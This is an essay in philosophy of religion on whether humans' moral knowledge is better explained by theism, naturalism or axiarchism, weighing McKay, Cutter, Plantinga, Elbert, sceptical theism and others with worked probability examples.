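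Other evidence may cancel the effect. The essay *The Argument from Moral Knowledge and Agency* makes a similar comparison, adding that people are also moved by moral reasons, though one can imagine creatures who knew what was right and didn't care. A reader's comment below it objects that people who know moral facts also know that the world contains a vast amount of evil, which seems surprising if a perfectly good God made it. Suppose this much evil is ten times as likely on naturalism as on theism. The factor of 12 then falls to 1.2, and someone who started out giving theism a 10% chance ends up giving it about 12%. Theists have replies to the problem of evil, and may reject that figure. But if they count our moral knowledge as evidence for God, they also have to consider how much evil we know there is.

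### Myrtle's morality machine

McKay supports the low number with the story of Myrtle, an inventor who loves green Jell-O but is too shy to tell her husband, Bert. She builds a machine that gives Bert whatever moral beliefs are most likely to make him prepare some. One day he believes that all husbands have a duty to make green Jell-O at a certain hour. Another day he is angry with Myrtle, so the machine makes him believe that she deserves punishment and that the right punishment is to serve her green Jell-O. Nearly all the beliefs it gives him are false.

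Myrtle then modifies the machine so that each time she flips the switch, it picks a goal at random from everything Bert could conceivably bring about and makes him believe he has an overriding duty to pursue it. He might feel bound to collect purple notebooks of a certain size or to sell nuclear secrets to terrorists. McKay thinks that if Bert knew about the machine, he would assume that most of his moral beliefs were false.

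A naturalist may object that evolution doesn't pick its results at random. McKay replies that the machine doesn't pick Bert's beliefs at random either. It always picks them because they serve its current goal, not because they are true. He says natural selection does the same, with survival and reproduction as the goal. In his view, survival is no more likely to align with what is truly good than one of the machine's random goals.

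This last claim is much harder to accept than the story, and Vavova's dilemma for debunkers applies to it. We are confident that Bert's beliefs are false because we already know that nobody has a duty to collect purple notebooks. If McKay may rely on that knowledge, a naturalist may rely on knowing that it is usually good for people to stay alive. A process that favors survival then looks far more likely to produce true moral beliefs than one that favors collecting notebooks.

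### A probability for every conceivable morality

McKay could answer that he doesn't need to know which goal is right. If there are a million possible goals and only one is right, a goal picked at random has a one in a million chance of being right. But those odds apply to survival only if survival is no more likely to be right than any other goal. McKay therefore needs to spread probability fairly evenly over a huge range of conceivable moralities, including ones in which what matters is purple notebooks.

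Cutter, who favours the same general conclusion as McKay, doubts that anyone can justify such a spread and suspects that it is a "brazen abuse" of probability theory. An analogy may make the spread look reasonable. Before looking at any evidence, nobody should be at all confident of the diameter, to the nearest inch, of the first planet that supported life. Perhaps, in the same way, nobody should be confident about how parents ought to treat their children before consulting their moral intuitions.

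A familiar problem is that if people can tell just by thinking that it is wrong to harm others, then harming and helping were never equally likely to be duties. McKay might reply that people should set aside everything they know by intuition. But the rules of probability require them to be certain of the truths of logic, which, as Cutter points out, they also seem to know by intuition.

Another problem is how to divide up the possibilities. Suppose all you know about a cube is that its sides are no more than two feet long. If you spread your confidence evenly over the possible lengths, the chance that the sides are no more than one foot long is a half. If you spread it evenly over the possible volumes, which go up to eight cubic feet, the chance is one in eight, and nothing about the cube gives you a reason to prefer either method.

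The same thing happens with survival. In criticising Enoch, McKay writes that human survival is no more likely to be good than to be bad or morally indifferent. If those three possibilities are equally likely, survival has a one-in-three chance of being good. Suppose people would have a one-in-two chance of reaching largely accurate moral beliefs if survival is good, and no chance otherwise. The probability of K given naturalism is then about 0.17, and someone who started out 10% confident in theism would end up about 29% confident. McKay also says that very few of the countless things that could have basic value actually do, which would make survival much less likely to be good. But he gives no reason to choose one way of dividing the possibilities over the other.

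### What follows if people do know right from wrong

McKay's argument assumes that people have largely accurate moral beliefs. A naturalist may ask whether she can use that assumption to estimate how likely such beliefs were to arise. She can't conclude that they were certain to arise just because they did. If Ann wins a lottery with a million tickets, her chance of winning was still one in a million.

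But Ann can use what she knows about the winning number. Suppose a machine gives people only tickets that end in 7, and the winning number ends in 7. Her chance of winning was then one in 100,000, ten times better than it first seemed. Similarly, if pain is bad and caring for children is good, we can use these facts to judge how lucky we were, because selection tends to produce social animals that avoid pain and look after their young. It would not be very surprising if such animals, once they could think about morality, got *some* of it right.

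A theist may reply that naturalists have no right to assume that pain is bad, because their view undermines the belief. This reply is relevant to the argument that naturalism leads to scepticism, but not to a comparison of explanations, where both sides accept that people have moral knowledge and ask what accounts for it. Someone who seriously doubted that pain was bad would have little moral knowledge left to explain.

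A better question for the theist to ask is why natural selection happens to promote things that are good. If basic moral truths are necessary, they could not have been different. Wielenberg also proposes that the laws of nature that led evolution to produce true moral beliefs may be necessary, which would leave no room for luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that many philosophers will think avoiding theism this way has a serious drawback.

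Cutter compares the moral case with the argument that certain physical constants fall within the narrow range that permits life. Linville has likewise suggested a "moral fine-tuning argument". Even if the constants could not have had other values, it can still seem an incredible coincidence that those values allow life. The comparison shows that necessity may not remove a coincidence, but not how improbable the coincidence is.

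A naturalist can therefore reject a value as low as 0.05 for beliefs about pain, children and returning favours. This is harder for the belief that strangers matter as much as relatives, because natural selection did much less to encourage it. K is the claim that people's moral beliefs are *largely* accurate, so the naturalist's estimate should depend on how much of morality resembles caring for children rather than impartial concern for strangers.

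### A Buddhist source of moral knowledge

McKay admits that his argument fails if naturalists have a plausible explanation of moral intuitions other than evolution and convention. Jones (2024) argues in *A Buddhist approach to moral knowledge without god* that they have one. According to some Buddhist traditions, people who free themselves from ignorance and attachment can have a kind of experience that gives them true moral intuitions. Jones thinks this explanation is naturalistic in McKay's sense and no less plausible than the theistic one.

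Part of this is plausible, since someone who stops craving wealth and status has less reason to overlook the people she harms. A slave trader who lost all attachment to his profits might see what he had been doing. But removing a source of error produces knowledge only if something else connects the person with the truth, just as cleaning a window helps you see the garden only if there is light. McKay can ask why a person free of attachment would know attitude-independent moral facts, and whether evolution gave people the capacity for such experiences for reasons unrelated to moral truth.

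The reply also helps some atheists more than others. McKay calls a view naturalistic if it has no designer who meant people to know right from wrong. Many Buddhists also believe in karma and rebirth, which stricter naturalists reject. If the explanation depends on a moral order in the universe, strict naturalists can't accept it, though other atheists can. If it depends only on meditation and training, strict naturalists can accept it, but they still have to explain why these practices lead people towards the truth.

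Even a small chance that Jones is right would weaken McKay's argument. Suppose a naturalist thinks there is a one in five chance that Jones is right, and that K would then be as likely as it is on theism. Her probability for K on naturalism rises from 0.05 to 0.16, and someone who started with a 10% credence in theism would reach about 29% instead of 57%.

### Plantinga's argument about all beliefs

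The philosopher Alvin Plantinga argues that evolution gives naturalists a reason to distrust *all* their beliefs. Selection favours useful behaviour, and false beliefs can produce it. In one of his examples, a prehistoric man called Paul likes the idea of being eaten by a tiger. Whenever he sees one, he thinks it is unlikely to eat him and runs off to look for one that is more likely to, so his desire and his false belief save his life. Plantinga thinks that if our own beliefs might be like Paul's, naturalists can't trust the reasoning that led them to naturalism.

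Paul's mistake is useful only because it happens to fit his unusual desire. To survive for long, he would need equally lucky combinations of mistaken beliefs and desires for cliffs, fires and poisonous berries. An animal that wants to live and is usually right about where things are can deal with all of them. Evolution therefore seems likely to produce fairly accurate beliefs about an animal's surroundings.

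McKay accepts that evolution can more plausibly explain this sort of knowledge, and considers his own argument stronger for that reason. If Plantinga is right, a naturalist has a reason to doubt naturalism itself, whereas McKay's argument would let her remain a naturalist without contradicting herself, provided she gives up the claim that people have largely accurate moral beliefs.

Plantinga's argument against naturalism creates a difficulty for theists who also accept the moral argument. The moral argument relies heavily on a contrast between beliefs about tigers, where evolution would tend to favor accurate ones, and beliefs about duties. If Plantinga is right, naturalists can't explain knowledge of tigers either, so moral knowledge is no longer a special problem for them.

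### The same argument turned against realism

A naturalist can agree that moral realism needs a designer and reject realism for that reason. The philosopher Matthew Bedke argues this way against non-naturalist realism. In a passage that Cutter quotes, Bedke objects that our being right about non-natural moral facts would require "something like a god rigging the ethical facts and the causal order".

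Hanna (2010), in *Cosmic Coincidence and Intuitive Non-Naturalism*, sets out Bedke's reasoning. If physical events have only physical causes and moral intuitions are physical events, then non-natural moral facts do not cause our intuitions. It would therefore take a cosmic coincidence for our intuitions to match the facts, and once we realise this, we should stop relying on our intuitions. Bedke compares our position to that of Bea, who has a strong intuition that non-physical goblins are at war around her. When she learns that a brain tumour fully explains the intuition, she should no longer trust it, even though the goblins might be there.

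Hanna objects that Bedke's standard would also rule out expecting the sun to rise tomorrow, the same problem that Sonny's belief posed for the explanatory link. Worse, the standard would undermine Bedke's own claim that all physical events have physical causes, because that claim goes beyond the cases scientists have examined. *Completing the Coincidence Argument Against Metaethical Nonnaturalism* (2025) examines several attempts to state a better condition, adds another and concludes that none is perfect.

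Even if Bedke's argument needs repair, his conclusion shows that the theist's evidence is open to dispute. Crummett and Swenson begin only from the claim that people have moral knowledge, which Street accepts. Suppose moral facts depend on attitudes, as Street thinks they do, in half of the 900 universes without a God, and that people know those facts in 60% of that half, or 270 universes. People know attitude-independent moral facts in about 23 of the other 450 godless universes and in 60 of the universes with a God. God now exists in only 60 of the about 353 universes where people have moral knowledge, or 17%.

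Crummett and Swenson would reject these figures, because they think it obvious that slavery would be wrong whatever anyone thought. For someone who shares their certainty, the 270 universes are ruled out, and God exists in 60 of the roughly 83 that remain, or nearly three quarters. That is more than the earlier 57%, because in this example half of the godless universes have no attitude-independent moral facts. Cutter similarly says that his own argument will not persuade people who are as sure of naturalism as they are that it is wrong to torture cats, but that it may persuade those who regard naturalism as merely a respectable guess.

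### Acting for the worlds where moral knowledge is possible

A practical version of the argument doesn't require believing that people have moral knowledge. It appears in *Even non-theists should act as if theism is true*, a November 2018 post by the user slicedonions on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good. The forum lists the post under *altruistic wager*.

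The argument starts from uncertainty about what kind of world we live in. If there are no real reasons to do anything, it makes no difference what we choose. If there are moral facts but nobody can discover them, we can't act on them. So when we decide what to do, we should consider only worlds where moral facts exist and people can know them. Unguided evolution probably would not give people such knowledge, so most of these worlds have a directing power. Even someone who thinks God is unlikely should therefore act as if God exists.

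With the earlier numbers, 60 of the 105 relevant universes have a God. But if someone starts out giving theism a probability of only one in 1,000, about 1% of the universes in which people have moral knowledge have a God. The rest are universes where she has misjudged how people come to know right from wrong, perhaps because reason can discover moral truths after all. After readers raised a similar objection, slicedonions weakened the conclusion to the claim that theism should guide a substantial share of the decisions of people who don't think it very improbable.

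The step that sets aside all the other worlds is harder to defend. Joe Carlsmith objects to a similar argument, the "realist's wager", on which people should act as if non-naturalist realism were true even if they think it improbable. He points out that following the wager would be horrible when an act would do a little good if realism is true and terrible harm if it is false. Suppose you think realism has a 1% chance of being true, and someone offers you a button that will give one child a sweet if realism is true and torture a thousand children if it is false. According to the wager, you should press it, because only the possibility that realism is true counts. Hardly anyone would press it, which suggests that we don't really believe nothing would matter without attitude-independent moral facts.

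Defenders may reply that moral reasons always outweigh reasons that depend on what people care about, so even a small chance that real moral reasons exist should decide the matter. But someone could invent another kind of reason that outweighs moral ones, and claim that a small chance of those should decide it instead. To resist this, defenders need some evidence that reasons with such overriding authority exist, not just the claim that they would matter greatly if they did.

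It is also unclear what acting as if God exists would involve. In the worlds slicedonions has in mind, the directing power has made people's moral beliefs largely accurate, so people should mostly do what already seems right to them after careful thought, such as keeping promises and helping the sick. The wager would change an atheist's behaviour only if God had also given commands she could not work out for herself, and the argument gives her no way to tell which of the many supposed commands are real.

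## Whether a designer, or a purpose in nature, would explain moral knowledge

Theists who argue from moral knowledge to God usually treat it as obvious that a good God could and would give people accurate moral beliefs. That claim needs as much scrutiny as naturalists' claims about evolution. Cutter thinks a fully satisfactory explanation must not leave a large coincidence or an explanatory disconnect between our moral beliefs and the moral facts. A theist therefore has to explain how God could have shaped people's beliefs and how God comes to know the moral facts.

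### Ways God could have guided us

Theists who accept evolution can say that God guided it. If a mutation that makes people more sympathetic to strangers appeared in a small band that a drought was about to wipe out, God could send rain. Cutter compares this to a government that occasionally steps into a market to help firms whose practices benefit society. God could also have caused the mutation itself, and Morton cites the philosopher Elliott Sober's argument that this is compatible with evolutionary theory. Biologists deny that mutations tend to arise because they would be useful, but a few arranged mutations among billions would not change the overall pattern, so nobody could expect to find evidence of them.

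God might instead have chosen the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe so that creatures with a sound moral sense would evolve without further help. This is simplest if the laws leave nothing to chance. If some physical events are truly random, as many physicists believe, the laws and initial state do not determine which mutations occur, and God would also have to know how the random events would turn out.

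Another possibility is that God gave human beings a rational soul late in their evolution, and with it the ability to see basic moral truths. Cutter points out that this ability could have lasted even if it did not itself help people survive, provided it was part of a general power of reasoning that did. A theist who accepts this account has to suppose that at some point some children could tell right from wrong although their parents could not.

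God could have guided culture too. Christian apologists often say that belief in human rights, equal dignity and special concern for the poor comes largely from Christianity. Cutter leaves open whether this is true, and notes that Christianity might have spread partly because its moral teachings are true, even if its teachings about God are false.

Any of these methods would remove the coincidence, if God wanted people to have accurate moral beliefs and knew which beliefs were accurate.

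### Moral leanings as divine commands

Cutter also suggests, more unusually, that God may have given people some inborn moral leanings that are themselves commands, laws "written on the heart" in St Paul's phrase. People generally ought to obey a legitimate authority, and God would be one. On this view, the leaning that makes people believe they must do something also helps make it true that they must.

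This resembles Street's view, on which people's attitudes help to make their moral beliefs true, but it does not imply that Caligula may torture people. Cutter thinks torture would be wrong even if God had never forbidden it. God's commands add further duties, much as a traffic law creates a duty to drive on the right when either side would have worked. God might also forbid something that is occasionally harmless, because people would deceive themselves about when it is harmless.

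The suggestion could support some beliefs that are otherwise hard to justify. Psychologists have asked people about a brother and sister who choose to have sex, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and suffer no harm to their relationship. Most people say it was wrong but cannot say why. Michael Huemer thinks we should distrust such reactions, because they may come from evolution or some other source of bias. On Cutter's account, the disgust people feel might be God's way of forbidding incest, in which case the act would be wrong even though nobody could give a reason.

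But people have felt the same disgust at many other things. Jeremy Bentham's contemporaries felt it about sex between men. Cutter accepts that only some leanings are commands, and suggests that these may be the ones God intends people to act on. Nobody can tell from the feeling which ones those are, so people would have to decide using their other moral beliefs, and they would need some other way of knowing that those beliefs are true.

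It is also doubtful that a leaning can be a command if the person who has it doesn't know where it came from. Suppose a manager wants her staff to stop using the back stairs, and has the stairs painted a colour that makes people uneasy. The staff may well avoid them, but she hasn't told them to. A theist can answer that conscience feels like an order, which is true for many people. However, someone can feel that she must keep a promise without thinking that anyone has told her to.

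### Does the theist assume what is in doubt?

Theists can naturally say that God would want people to know right from wrong because a morally perfect being would want its creatures to be good, and they cannot be good without moral knowledge. Morton points out that these are moral claims, and debunkers doubt that we know any. If that doubt prevents Enoch from assuming that survival is good, it also prevents theists from assuming that God would want us to be good.

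Morton asks whether theists can answer debunkers without using moral premises. He leaves open whether such premises are allowed, but if they are, Enoch has an answer too, and theists lose much of their supposed advantage. Morton proposes a narrower restriction on premises. Debunkers attack knowledge of moral truths that hold whatever anyone's attitudes are, so a theist may still appeal to a reason that depends entirely on God's attitudes. Even a realist can agree that some reasons depend on attitudes in this way. For example, someone who enjoys dancing has a reason to go to a party that someone who hates dancing lacks, because of what each of them likes.

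In Morton's first proposal, God wants what is good for us simply because he loves us, and it is good for us to resemble him. God knows every moral truth and always does what he has moral reason to do, so people who know the moral truth are more like him and more likely to act as he would. Morton thinks this does not rely on any disputed moral claim, because it would hold whether morality was about happiness, promises or paperclips. He says resembling God is good for us because it makes us happier or satisfies our desires, and that benefits of this kind can depend on our own attitudes.

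But moral knowledge would not make people happier under every conceivable morality. Suppose the moral truth were that everyone should spend their lives in pain making paperclips. Conscientious people would be much happier if they never found out. A theist could say that God would compensate them after death, but this requires another assumption about what God would do.

His other proposal avoids this problem by appealing to God's desire for his own glory. A creation that resembles God glorifies him, so he has a reason to give people moral knowledge whether or not it benefits them. Morton admits that God may want glory only because it is good for him to be glorified. If so, the explanation again depends on a moral truth.

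If God loves us because loving us is good, the explanation again relies on a moral claim. If he just happens to love us, his love does not follow from his goodness, and the theist has to assume it separately. Crummett and Swenson find theism attractive partly because all God's essential features follow from his perfection. A theist who adopts either of Morton's proposals gives up some of that simplicity.

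Morton also has to assume that God has no stronger reason to keep people ignorant. He treats this as a background condition rather than part of the explanation. If you walk to a shop because you want a drink, your desire explains the walk, while the lack of a stronger desire to stay at home merely allows it. This distinction is reasonable, but a debunker can still ask how anyone knows the condition holds, because what God has most reason to do may depend on the moral truth.

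Theists nevertheless have an advantage over Enoch, whose explanation works only if survival is good. If only paperclips mattered, natural selection would still have led people to care for their children instead. A God who knew the truth would have had some reason to tell them, though an all-powerful God could also have made the paperclips himself. God could have guided people towards many different moral truths, so the theist mainly has to assume that the truth is not one God would have reason to hide.

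Theists could avoid the problem by saying that God has told people what is right, for example in scripture. Morton sees nothing wrong with this in principle, but thinks it requires God to have revealed the right truths clearly. This explanation would also be hard to apply to atheists, who know that cruelty is wrong without accepting scripture's authority.

### How God would know

If moral facts cause nothing, they do not cause God's beliefs either. Crummett and Swenson answer that God by nature believes all truths, so he could not have false moral beliefs, just as Bob, who is by nature a human being, could not become a tree.

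If God is by nature omniscient, he must know the moral facts, but this does little to explain how he knows them. Suppose someone told you that her neighbour always knows which horse will win because he is by nature a being who knows the results of races. If there were such a being, he would know the results, but you would still wonder how. In the theist's favour, God's moral knowledge is part of his knowledge of everything, so it is not an arbitrary power. The moral fact is also part of the explanation, since God believes that cruelty is wrong because he believes every truth and it is true that cruelty is wrong.

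Cutter prefers to say that God perceives moral facts directly. If God perceives that people have a duty to keep their promises, that fact is part of what he perceives and helps to explain his belief. His belief explains why he gave people the intuition that they should keep promises, and the intuition explains their belief. On this account, moral facts explain human moral beliefs even if no human ever perceives one. The usual reason for doubting that humans perceive moral facts is that their false intuitions feel the same as their true ones. This reason does not apply to God.

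A naturalist may reply that it is at least as hard to understand how God could be in contact with facts that have no location or effects as it is to understand how a person could. The naturalist may add that if we can accept an unexplained power in God, we could instead attribute it to human beings and leave God out. The theist's best answer is that such a power is less surprising in a perfect mind than in animals that evolved to find food and avoid predators. This is fair, but the theist's explanation then depends heavily on how plausible it was, before considering moral knowledge, that such a mind exists.

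God's moral knowledge would be easier to explain if morality depended on him. If keeping promises is right because God wants people to keep them, he can know it is right by knowing what he wants. Crummett and Swenson worry that this makes morality arbitrary, because God's reason for wanting people to keep their promises could not then be that it is right. It also gives up moral realism in the strict sense, since what is right would depend on God's attitudes, though not on any human's.

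Some theists say that morality depends on God's nature and not on his wishes. In *Is an Ethics without God Possible?*, a special issue of the journal *Religions*, one contributor takes this view from the Mu'tazilites, a medieval school of Islamic theology. This view makes morality less arbitrary if God's nature could not have been different. But is kindness good because God is kind, or is God good partly because he is kind? If the second is true, some standard of goodness doesn't depend on God, and we again have to explain how he knows it.

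Harrison (2025), in *Why Ethics Requires a God and Is Safer from Evolutionary Debunking Threats*, accepts that moral reasons depend on a mind's attitudes. Harrison argues that to have a reason to do something is for Reason to favour your doing it, and that only a mind can favour anything, so Reason is a mind. This god, Reason, need not be all-powerful or perfectly good. Harrison admits that she could conceivably have wanted people to torture babies, and thinks that when our reason tells us "never", it expresses how strongly she opposes it, much as a parent does by saying "never accept a lift from a stranger".

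According to Harrison, this answers the debunker. Anyone who argues assumes that there are reasons to believe what is true. If those reasons come from a god who wants us to believe truths, she must wish us well to some extent, so she probably also wants us to be kind to one another. This inference is weak, because a general gives his scouts accurate maps whether or not he cares about the scouts. The idea that reasons come from a god is also questionable, because we say that the evidence favours one theory over another without thinking that the evidence has a mind.

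### A designer who wanted something else

If Harrison's god need not be perfectly good, other designers need not be either. A designer might have wanted obedient workers or a dramatic world. Cutter acknowledges that merely supposing a designer had some purpose gives little reason to expect moral knowledge. Only a designer who cares about what is good would be likely to provide it.

Suppose that half of all possible designers are good, and that the others make largely accurate moral beliefs no more likely than naturalism does. Using the earlier probabilities of such beliefs, 0.6 given a good God and 0.05 given naturalism, the probability given a designer of either sort is 0.325. That is 6.5 times the probability given naturalism, compared with 12 times for a good God alone.

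Cutter thinks we can mostly ignore designers with aims other than goodness, because a being who aims at goodness is less arbitrary than one who aims at, say, spaghetti. The argument is persuasive for an aim as odd as that, but less so for a designer who simply wants to be obeyed. And if there are many basic moral truths, about promises, pain, fairness and so on, aiming at goodness may be less simple than it sounds.

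### The evidence of moral error

If there is a God who wants people to know right from wrong, that God seems to have only partly succeeded. Elbert (2021) uses this to argue for atheism in *God and the Problem of Blameless Moral Ignorance*. A perfectly good God would want people to act rightly in serious matters, and they can do that on purpose only if they know what is right. So if such a God existed, everyone who sincerely tried to find out what is right would learn enough to act rightly in those matters. Elbert concludes that there is no such God because some people sincerely try and still don't know.

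Elbert uses the history of slavery to support the claim about sincere people. Augustine, Aquinas, Luther and Calvin all thought slavery was sometimes permissible, while other Christians read the same Bible and concluded that it never was. Among secular thinkers, Hobbes and Locke defended slavery, and Diderot and Condorcet opposed it. It is hard to believe that everyone who defended it was lazy or wicked. *The Arguments from Confusion* also uses moral disagreements among Christians as evidence against God, including those about whether God hates certain people.

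Such error can weaken the case for God without disproving God's existence. In the earlier example, people had largely accurate moral beliefs in 60 of the 100 universes with a God and 45 of the 900 without one. Suppose that blameless error on the scale of slavery occurs in 20% of those 60 universes and 80% of those 45. Then only 12 universes with a God and 36 without one match what we observe. The evidence now favors theism by a factor of 3 instead of 12, and someone who began with 10% confidence in theism should end with 25% instead of 57%.

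A theist can try to show that God would allow such error more often than this, perhaps because it is valuable for people to work out moral truths over many generations. Elbert replies that it would be no worse to start with the knowledge, and that a just being would not make some people suffer for other people's moral development. This objection is serious in the case of slavery, because the slaves suffered while it was the owners who needed to learn.

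Another suggestion is that God made people depend on one another for knowledge, which is usually good but lets mistakes spread. Elbert answers that God could have given everyone a conscience strong enough to resist a corrupt society, and let them depend on others for the rest of their knowledge. Such a conscience would not take away anyone's freedom, since people often do what they know is wrong.

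Some theists also believe that God knows what each person would freely do in any situation, so he might withhold moral knowledge from people who would only ignore it. That could explain some cases, but it does not fit John Newton well, because he campaigned against the slave trade once he came to think it was wrong.

A better reply is that much moral error is blameworthy, such as that of people who profited from slavery. But Elbert needs only some blameless error, and many children in ancient Athens must have grown up with slavery and never met anyone who questioned it.

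Elbert's objection to the reply that God permits moral error for some greater good is less convincing. He argues that if some good were great enough to justify slavery, slavery would not be wrong. But a good reason to *permit* an act need not be a good reason to do it. The police may let a burglary go ahead to catch the whole gang, but the burglary is still wrong.

People have most often made moral mistakes about foreigners, captives and others who could neither repay them nor retaliate, which is where we would expect natural selection to mislead them. A theist who thinks God guided evolution needs to explain why the guidance was weakest there. She could say that God wanted people to know about pain and promises from the start but to discover the wrongness of slavery for themselves. That explanation fits the evidence, but only because she chose it to fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's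 *Skeptical Theism* warns against rescuing a theory in this way, as when someone adds extra loops to Mars's orbit to keep the theory that it goes round the earth.

If she has independent reasons to expect such error in half of the universes with both a God and largely accurate beliefs, her confidence in theism rises from 10% to about 45%. Such error would cancel the support moral knowledge gives theism only if it were at least 12 times as likely under naturalism as under theism.

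### Unknown reasons

Many theists answer the problem of evil by saying that we should not expect to understand God's reasons. *Sceptical theists* think we know too little about good and evil to judge whether God has good reasons for permitting suffering. Maitzen, in *The Moral Skepticism Objection to Skeptical Theism*, quotes Michael Bergmann's version of this view, which is that we have no good reason to think that the goods and evils we know of are representative of all possible ones, or that we know which evils God has to permit to achieve which goods.

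Sceptical theists can therefore say that God had an unknown reason for letting people believe slavery was acceptable. But he might also have one for letting us be wrong about nearly everything. Maitzen points out that it can be right to deceive a murderer about where his intended victim is hiding, so a good being may sometimes deceive. If we know as little about God's purposes as sceptical theists think, we cannot rule out that he has deceived us on a large scale. *The Problem of Evil, Skeptical Theism and Moral Epistemology* (2021) concludes that this sort of scepticism threatens all moral knowledge.

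One defence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Bergmann among others, is that people can know things without first ruling out that God is deceiving them. For example, you can know there is a tree outside your window without an argument against divine deception. This is plausible, but a naturalist can also say that she knows cruelty is wrong without first proving that evolution did not mislead her. The theist will reply that naturalists have a reason to expect their moral beliefs to be wrong, while sceptical theists merely cannot say how likely it is that God has deceived them.

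That reply may save the sceptical theist's moral knowledge, but it undermines her argument from moral knowledge to God. To estimate that people would have largely accurate moral beliefs in 60% of universes with a God, she has to know roughly what God would do. Some sceptical theists reject the argument that the pain we observe is more likely without God, because they deny that anyone can predict how much pain there would be if he existed. Someone who cannot predict whether God would prevent a child's murder has little basis for predicting that he would teach people ethics.

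A sceptical theist might say that she doubts only our understanding of particular events, not our understanding of God's general aims. A woman's colleagues may not know why she let her son fail a test and still be sure that she wants him to get an education. But they would be less sure if he had never been to school. Similarly, the more evil a sceptical theist thinks is beyond our understanding, the less she can say about God's aims.

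Sceptical theism also makes it harder to know what we ought to do, because it implies that any evil we could stop might serve an unknown good. Maitzen imagines a man who knows nothing of modern medicine, except that strangely dressed people sometimes save the dying by cutting them open. He finds such a person about to cut into his unconscious wife. He may be permitted to attack the surgeon, but Maitzen thinks he is not obliged to, because he knows that he might be preventing a cure. If sceptical theists are right, we all seem to be in his position whenever we could prevent something terrible.

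Sceptical theists can answer that our duties depend on the goods and evils we know about, even if God's duties do not. This seems right in most cases. The man has heard of real cures that look like attacks, but a neighbour who hears a child being beaten has no such information. However, a sceptical theist also believes that if the neighbour does nothing, God will have had a good reason for letting the beating happen, and this is an awkward thing to believe while deciding whether to intervene.

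### Purpose without a designer

A person can think that nature has a purpose without believing that anyone gave it one. *Axiarchism* is the view that the natural world has certain basic features because it is good that it has them. Most theists could accept this, since they think God created the world for the sake of the good, but Cutter also describes versions without God. Thomas Nagel suggested in 2012 that some fundamental laws of nature are *teleological*, meaning that they direct the world towards valuable outcomes. John Leslie and Derek Parfit suggested that it could be a basic truth that the world is a certain way because it is good for the world to be that way.

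Under the ordinary laws of physics, the path of a thrown ball depends on its position, its speed and the forces on it. Under a teleological law, what happens would also depend on what it leads to. For example, if two mutations were otherwise equally likely, such a law might favour the one that would eventually produce creatures who could tell right from wrong. An atheist can accept that such laws exist, but a naturalist cannot.

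If moral knowledge is one of the goods towards which the world tends, it is no longer a coincidence that people have it. Whether moral facts also help to explain people's beliefs depends on what the law favours. If it favours creatures who believe that cruelty is wrong, the wrongness of cruelty plays no part in explaining their belief, and it looks like a new coincidence that the law favours a true belief. If it instead favours creatures whose moral beliefs are *true*, the wrongness of cruelty helps to explain why the law led people to condemn cruelty rather than admire it.

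This is an explanatory link, but it is hard to picture how it would work, because the account includes nothing that knows the moral truth and passes it on. Cutter thinks axiarchists who don't believe in God might do better to say that human beings can perceive moral facts directly. Such a power would be less odd in a universe with a purpose than in one without. If something like a mind, though not a God, is at the foundation of nature, that mind might perceive the moral facts instead. But Cutter doubts that axiarchists of this kind could treat people's moral leanings as commands, since a law of nature has no authority over anyone.

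Moral error is easier to explain if nature has only a weak tendency towards the good, since nobody would expect such a tendency to succeed as reliably as an all-powerful God. But a weak tendency also makes moral knowledge less likely. Suppose it gives largely accurate moral beliefs a probability of 0.3, and that error like the acceptance of slavery then has a probability of 0.5. The figures for naturalism were 0.05 and 0.8, so the evidence favours this view over naturalism by a factor of 3.75, slightly more than the factor of 3 for theism. Someone who initially gave it a 1% chance against naturalism would still give it only about 4%.

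Cutter finds axiarchism fairly plausible at the outset because goodness seems simpler and more fundamental than most other things the world might be directed towards, an idea that goes back at least to Plato. Axiarchism might also explain why the laws of nature are elegant, why they permit life and why there is consciousness, so moral knowledge would not be its only support. Theists can say much the same about God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that naturalism is also a risky claim about the whole universe, so naturalists cannot assume it without evidence.

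The main reason to start with a low probability is that goodness never seems to bring things about by itself. It would be good if every sick child recovered, but children recover because of medicine and their immune systems, and many do not recover. When something does happen because it is good, as when a nurse sits up with a frightened patient, a person has usually seen that it is good and acted. Theists can say that God is such a person. Leslie and Parfit have to say that goodness explains why a whole universe exists, without anyone acting to bring it about, although goodness apparently cannot produce much smaller effects by itself.

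Axiarchism would also change what many atheist realists believe about morality. Non-naturalists usually hold that moral facts cause nothing. But if the world is as it is because that is good, facts about goodness help explain nearly everything, whether or not we call the explanation causal.
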